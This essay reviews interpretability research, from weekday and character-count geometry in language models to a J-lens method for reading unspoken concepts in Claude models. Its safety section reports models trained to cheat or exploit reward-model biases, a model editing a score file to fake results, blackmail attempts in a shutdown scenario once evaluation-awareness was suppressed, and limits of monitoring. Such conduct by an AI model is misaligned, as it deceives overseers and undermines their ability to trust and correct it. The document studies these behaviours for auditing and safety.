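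They then tested whether models use the circles. On questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. The researchers replaced the starting day's position on the circle with another day's, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer to match the new day almost as well as replacing the layer's whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of 49 right, so finding such a shape does not prove that the model can use it. The search also found few interpretable shapes, and the researchers did not know why.

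They also reported that "very early on Monday" moves the activation a little towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. When they pushed the activation steadily around the circle in an early layer, the model's output hardly changed near each day, then changed quickly between days. Moving it partway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train. In ordinary text, too, the activations fell into seven clusters with little between them.

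This does not affect the finding about weekday arithmetic, because that experiment only moved activations from one day to another. But it weakens the case for drawing a smooth curve through a few points and treating every position on the curve as meaningful.

### Counting characters along a curve

Character counts are a better test case, because every value from 1 to 150 occurs in ordinary documents. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. Gurnee was first author and one of three core research contributors.

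When the Gettysburg Address is wrapped at 40 characters, its first line is "Four score and seven years ago our", which takes up 34. The next word, "fathers", needs eight more with its space, so it goes on the next line. The model receives tokens without character counts, so it must calculate the current line's length, infer the limit from earlier lines, subtract, and compare the remainder with the length of the next word. It does this reliably by the third line.

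Several attention heads in the first layer produce a rough estimate of the number of characters in the line so far. Near the start of a line, each head attends to the last newline. Further along, it spreads its attention over recent tokens. The estimate is roughly the number of tokens times four, the average token length, with a correction if recent tokens are longer or shorter than usual. Each head specialises in a different stretch of the line, and its output follows an almost straight path, but the heads' outputs add up to a curve. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and adding heads from the second layer raises it to 0.97.

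To see the curve, the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, and within them the counts formed a twisting line somewhat like a helix. A linear probe also predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but that result alone would not have revealed the curve's shape.

The curve bends through a few dimensions, which keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without making some vectors much longer than others. If 150 counts lay along one straight line, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart or the largest would need enormous activations. Giving each count its own dimension would avoid this but waste space. The curve also has ripples, so a count's similarity to others falls below zero with distance and then rises again. The team got the same pattern from a simulation in which points on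 a six-dimensional sphere attracted their neighbours and repelled the rest.

The model compares the count with the line width, which it stores on a similar curve at each newline. An attention head determines where to attend by transforming two vectors and taking their dot product, which is large when the transformed vectors point the same way. Certain heads, which the authors call boundary heads, rotate the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

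A simplified version uses a circle with 6 degrees per character. A width of 50 sits at 300 degrees and a count of 42 at 252. Suppose the head adds 30 degrees, or five characters. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so at a count of 42 it is 0.95. At 45, with exactly five characters left, it peaks at 1, and at 20 it is −0.87. The same head works for any width, because only the difference matters. If both quantities lay on straight lines, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep rising with no peak to mark the boundary. (This circle repeats after 60 characters, which is one reason a real model needs more dimensions.)

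The head in the main example gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, so the model combines about three heads with different offsets to get a finer estimate.

In the model's late layers, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary ranks a true line break above a non-break 91% of the time.

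Several interventions support the account. Deleting the six-dimensional count subspace substantially hurt the model's predictions only when the next token was a newline. In a prompt with 42 characters on the line, replacing the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts changed whether the model broke the line. Changing the model's estimate of how many characters were left had the corresponding effect.

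The team also built an optical illusion for the model. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", a marker in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew these heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break, which originally had a probability of 79%. Of 180 two-character insertions, most had only a moderate effect, and most of the very disruptive ones looked like code or separators. This is good evidence for the mechanism because the team used it to predict a failure and then found that failure.

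### Whether shapes replace features

The learned features describe the same curve in pieces. Ten features cover the counts. Each is active over its own range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges are wider for higher counts. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count falls between them. Rebuilding the activations from these ten features alone closely reproduces the curve, with slight kinks.

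An SAE could in principle keep dividing a curve into smaller pieces. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) worked out when training favours this. Suppose a curve appears in 10% of activations and one more piece lowers the error there by 0.01, an average gain of 0.001. A rare feature found in one activation in 10,000 might remove an error of 1 there, an average gain of only 0.0001. Training then favours the extra piece. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million distinct ones. The paper leaves open whether this happens in real models.

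Gurnee and colleagues found that SAE dictionaries of different sizes divided the character-count curve in much the same places, although some features also split by line width. But when Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, all five spread curves over many partly redundant features. They conclude that geometric objects should be the basic units of interpretability. They also recovered known shapes, and a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements, by grouping features that tend to fire together or exclude each other. They call this method a workaround, because features with mixed roles blur the groups.

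Gurnee and colleagues take a more moderate position. They hold that features and curves can both be true descriptions of the same object. With features alone, the comparison of count and width is a long list of interactions between pairs of features, while with curves it is one rotation. They call the extra length a "complexity tax".

The authors needed the features to find the curves. They had first tried probes and interventions without success, partly because they did not yet know that line width and character count were separate variables, or that the width was stored at newlines. Even the features were confusing until the team tried them on synthetic text. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on openly available models, finds similar features for position and reports that automatic labels often miss their role in counting.

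The moderate position seems right on this evidence. A curve is the better description when a quantity varies continuously and the model transforms the whole range at once, as it does with character counts. For weekdays, seven points may be enough. Finding a curve also takes a lot of researcher time and works best when someone can already name and measure the quantity. Gurnee and colleagues had no geometric account of the semantic parts of the line-breaking task, such as choosing the word "aluminum", and relied entirely on features there.

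## What reading unspoken concepts offers safety

Gurnee's studies of neurons and curves contribute only indirectly to safer AI, the aim of his thesis, because a model's ability to count characters isn't dangerous. The July 2026 paper that introduced the J-lens is a more direct test. In it, Gurnee and colleagues use one method to look for hidden motives in Claude models, to change the models' answers, and to explain the effects of a new kind of training.

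Gurnee is the first of 16 authors. He conceived the lens with Jack Lindsey, wrote the first implementation with Mateusz Piotrowski, and then led its development. He also ran early experiments on the concepts a model uses in internal reasoning. Lindsey supervised the project, and he, Gurnee and Nicholas Sofroniew led the drafting. Gurnee can therefore claim much of the credit for the method, but the whole team made the safety claims.

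### How the J-lens works

Suppose someone slightly changes an activation in the middle of a model. This changes the final layer at the same token position and at later ones, and so changes which words the model is likely to produce there. The Jacobian is a table of these effects. It lists how much each number in the final layer changes per unit of change in each number of the activation. The researchers computed it on 1,000 prompts resembling the model's training text and took an average for each layer ℓ:

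J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final residual stream at the same position or a later one. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's own output step:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The norm function rescales the vector, W_U turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In effect, a single matrix replaces all the remaining layers. The researchers then look at the most probable tokens.

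The averaging matters because an activation's effect in a single prompt reflects both what it represents and what the model is using it for there. In an invented example, adding one unit of a "spider" direction raises the score of the word "spider" by 2 in each of four contexts. It raises the score of "eight" by 4 in the one context that asks about legs, and by 0 in the other three. The legs context alone would rank "eight" first, but the lens ranks "spider" first because its average is 2 and the average for "eight" is 1.

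Two older methods also turn activations into words. The logit lens applies the output step directly, without J_ℓ, and tends to give meaningless fragments in earlier layers. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output, so it skips the intermediate steps. On a question that requires identifying Mars before answering "red", the J-lens lists "color", "Mars" and "red" in successive layers, while the tuned lens lists "red" from about a third of the way through the network.

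The J-lens gives each token a vector in the residual stream. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a combination of enough J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activations that a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, can reproduce when combined with nonnegative weights. The J-space part of any other activation is the nearest point in that space. This part typically accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

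### Whether the model uses these concepts

A readout might only reflect a decision that the model makes elsewhere. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares such a readout to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To test this possibility, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was high in the readout just before the model answered "Soccer". The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors in the activation, leaving the rest unchanged. For example, an activation with 3 units of "Soccer" and 0.5 of "Rugby" would now have 0.5 of "Soccer" and 3 of "Rugby". After the swap, the model answered "Rugby".

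The researchers repeated this in 14 categories, choosing replacements that were not among the model's ten most likely answers. The replacement reached the top five in 88% of trials. This is less surprising given that they had built each vector from its effect on the model's words.

A better comparison uses a representation derived without the lens. The researchers recorded the activation just before the model responded to "Tell me about" a given concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into its J-space part, which had only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Then they scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swaps.

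They ran a similar comparison on two-step questions, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" The prompt never mentions a spider, but "spider" appears in the readout, and swapping it for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item: replacement in the top five | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
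| J-space part of a separately measured representation | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of that representation | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the relevant J-space contents held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The two-step results are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed a concept that was not the word the model was about to say. Swapping this intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, by a median of about 17%, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. This counts against the objection that the "spider" vector contains a bit of "8", so that the swap changes the answer directly. The method is still far from reliable. When the researchers applied the same swaps to 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer came first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Most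 failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap.

A lot of the model's processing also bypasses the J-space. The researchers showed the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The researchers also returned to the line-breaking task from the character-counting study. While the model wrapped text, no counts appeared in the readout, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When they asked the model for the number of characters, counts did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

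The model used the line length in both cases, but the lens revealed it only when the task required the model to report the number or reason with it. Monitoring a model by reading its J-space could therefore miss information the model is acting on.

Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position gave similar results. In the most extensive version of this test, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while multiple-choice scores and sentiment classification barely changed. Performance on school-level maths problems fell much less if the model could write out its working. The J-space seems to hold intermediate steps that the model would otherwise have to write out, so it is a natural place to look for those steps when a model stops writing them down.

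The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory that a thought becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, gave feedback on earlier versions of the paper. Gurnee and colleagues claim a resemblance in function and take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

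### Looking for hidden motives

An auditing tool is easiest to test on a model whose fault is already known. The team used two models that colleagues had deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. At the start of its answers to 40 ordinary coding requests, its readouts often contained words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick", while a normal model's contained almost none. The other had learned to exploit supposed biases in the reward models that score answers during training, and to conceal this from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts even when the question was unrelated, such as 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in the comparison model's readouts or in the logit lens output.

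These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew what to look for. They counted a list of deception words in one case and the words "reward" and "bias" in the other. An auditor who did not know the fault would have to pick those words out of everything else in the readout. In addition, the cheating model's suspicious words appeared after it had trained on documents about cheating, but before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat in practice. Such words may therefore partly reflect what a model has read, and they don't by themselves establish intent.

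Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to review the paper, makes a related point: training a model to misbehave can leave it representing the topic of that training all the time, which would make the fault unusually easy to find. Nanda was nonetheless very impressed by the reward-model case, because uncovering that hidden goal had originally taken many researchers a good deal of work. (Nanda now leads a rival team at Google DeepMind but, as Gurnee's former mentor, is not a stranger to the author.)

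Production models are a harder test, because nobody has a list of their faults. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for interpretability news and received fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported invented progress. The readout on the search results contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had taken them for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it retrieves. Nanda would not have thought of that explanation from reading the transcript, and considers this strong evidence that the lens is a useful source of hypotheses. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead, and "manipulation" appeared in the readout as the model typed the false numbers.

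The team also tested whether recognising an evaluation changes what a model does. They used a scenario in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The readouts included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the vectors for words like "fake" and "simulation", it attempted blackmail in 13 runs, or 7%. It still refused in the great majority of runs, usually on ethical grounds.

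Nanda has a good objection to the causal claim. Removing these vectors also cut the rate at which the model wrote that the scenario was a test, from 71% to 3%. What a model writes affects what it does next, so the extra blackmail could come from the model no longer writing this rather than from losing its unspoken recognition of the test. Either way, the experiment is decent evidence that awareness of testing restrains the model, so a developer who sees zero blackmail in a test should not expect zero in deployment.

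### Training what a model might say

If a model reasons with representations of words it could say, then changing what it would say when asked to reflect should change how it behaves even when it isn't asked to reflect. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

The researchers took 10,000 task prompts, let Claude Haiku 4.5 begin work on each, and stopped it partway through. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce example answers, they gave Haiku 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and asked it to apply the relevant ones to the task. They deleted the principles from the final training examples and trained the model only on the answers, so it never practised the honest action itself.

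In the evaluations, nobody asked the model to reflect, and it did not reflect in writing. One test used 27 transcripts in which an agent fails to find a software bug, plants one, and then has to report its progress. Another used 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to win more business. A language model graded the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (deceptive).

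The researchers then removed J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active after training (176 words for the first test and 63 for the second). If these concepts caused the improvement, removing them should undo it.

| Test and model | Score | Score after removing the ethics-related vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug, original model | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fabricated bug, after reflection training | 0.07 | 0.22 |
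| Deceptive role-play, original model | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Deceptive role-play, after reflection training | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The result is clearest on the fabricated bugs, where the removal had no effect on the original model and eliminated most of the trained model's gain. The role-play result is much weaker. The removal made both models more deceptive, and the trained model kept most of its advantage over the original, which fell from 0.33 to 0.25. The authors suggest that the remaining advantage depends on J-space contents outside their word list, or on changes the lens does not capture.

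This training method looks promising because a developer can write down a principle without demonstrating the right behaviour in every situation. The authors do not yet know how broadly it generalises. Nanda liked the experiment but thought it provided little evidence about the J-lens theory in particular, since other accounts of how models work could have motivated the same training. That seems right about the drop in deception, but the removal test on fabricated bugs ties the effect to specific J-lens vectors.

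The two uses may also conflict. If a developer trains a model in a way that fills its J-space with "honest" and "ethical", those words become weaker evidence that it is about to act honestly. In these tests behaviour also improved, but that may not hold for every model or principle.

### How far to trust the lens

The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a plan whose central idea has no one-word name may not appear clearly at all. The lens also doesn't show how concepts combine. A readout with "user", "deceive" and "refuse" could come from a model that intends to deceive the user or from one that is refusing to. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The researchers can't tell whether those layers contain nothing the model could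 put into words or contain something the lens fails to detect.

The line-breaking experiment exposed the worst limitation for safety, which is that a habit can bypass the J-space. The authors warn that this might include a bad habit if training has reinforced it often enough. They say they "do not feel comfortable" claiming that monitoring the J-space is sufficient, or that every sophisticated plan must appear there. In its summary, Anthropic is optimistic that the lens will catch problems other monitoring would miss, but that doesn't mean it will catch all of them.

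Nanda reaches a similar conclusion. He sees strong evidence that models keep a kind of working memory for intermediate results, both in the swaps and in an arithmetic example where 21, 42 and 49 appear in the order the model needs them. He considers the J-lens a noisy approximation to that memory, about as useful as SAEs but cheaper and easier to run. His group reproduced a range of the findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B with only 25 prompts. They also noticed Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" in the readouts for ambiguous sentences, and suppressing these tokens seemed to make the model worse at working out the context. If that holds up, some readouts show the operation a model is performing as well as the concepts it is using.

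Nanda most wants data on false alarms. In a small test on Qwen2.5-7B, one reader of the review tried to detect when the model had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and a simple method based on word frequencies scored 0.690, a smaller difference than the margin the reader had set in advance. The lens raised no false alarms on the control inputs. One test on a small model is limited evidence, but this is the right kind of comparison to run.

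Other methods avoid the one-word limit. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in prose and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Anthropic used this method in its audit of Opus 4.6 and also found cases where the model believed, without saying so, that it was in a test. A sentence can express who is deceiving whom, which a list of words can't. But the method takes more compute, and a fluent description may include things that are not in the activation, so agreement between the two methods is stronger evidence than either result alone.

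### What interpretability is for

Some researchers had stopped trying to explain whole models before the J-lens appeared. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that they would now work directly on problems that matter for safety, because they were disappointed by progress on full reverse-engineering, including their own. They recommend choosing a task with a measurable result, trying the simplest methods first, and inventing new ones only when those fail.

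Nanda, Engels and colleagues base much of their case on SAEs. The team had spent much of 2024 improving them, largely by measures of reconstruction and sparsity, and felt they had learned little about whether SAEs were useful. They go further than Gurnee's 2024 test of SAEs by asking whether an SAE helps with a task someone needs done. In their main example, Anthropic researchers wanted to stop Sonnet 4.5 from recognising its alignment tests. No method, including SAEs, worked better than subtracting a single direction, which the researchers had found by comparing two prompts.

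The workspace paper does fairly well by this standard. Uncovering a hidden goal in a deliberately misaligned model is one of the tasks the DeepMind team recommends, and the reflection experiment has a measurable result that matters. But the project began with the question of which internal states a model can report, not with a safety problem. The DeepMind team accepts such curiosity-driven work if researchers limit their time on it and then check their insights on a real task. The team also describes full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and does not ask everyone to abandon it.

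Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year, it has shifted towards research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new ways of describing model cognition at different levels of abstraction. Only Lindsey signed the update, so it is not evidence of Gurnee's own view.

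One of Lindsey's reasons is that developers currently catch many problems by reading what a model writes, including its written reasoning, and this may work less well as models do more of their thinking internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have already misbehaved in the real world, including by attacking people's computer systems, and someone has to work out why. The J-lens uses little enough compute to help both catch problems and explain them. Once a developer has computed J_ℓ, each readout takes one matrix multiplication per layer, so they can scan large numbers of transcripts and pass the suspicious ones to a person.
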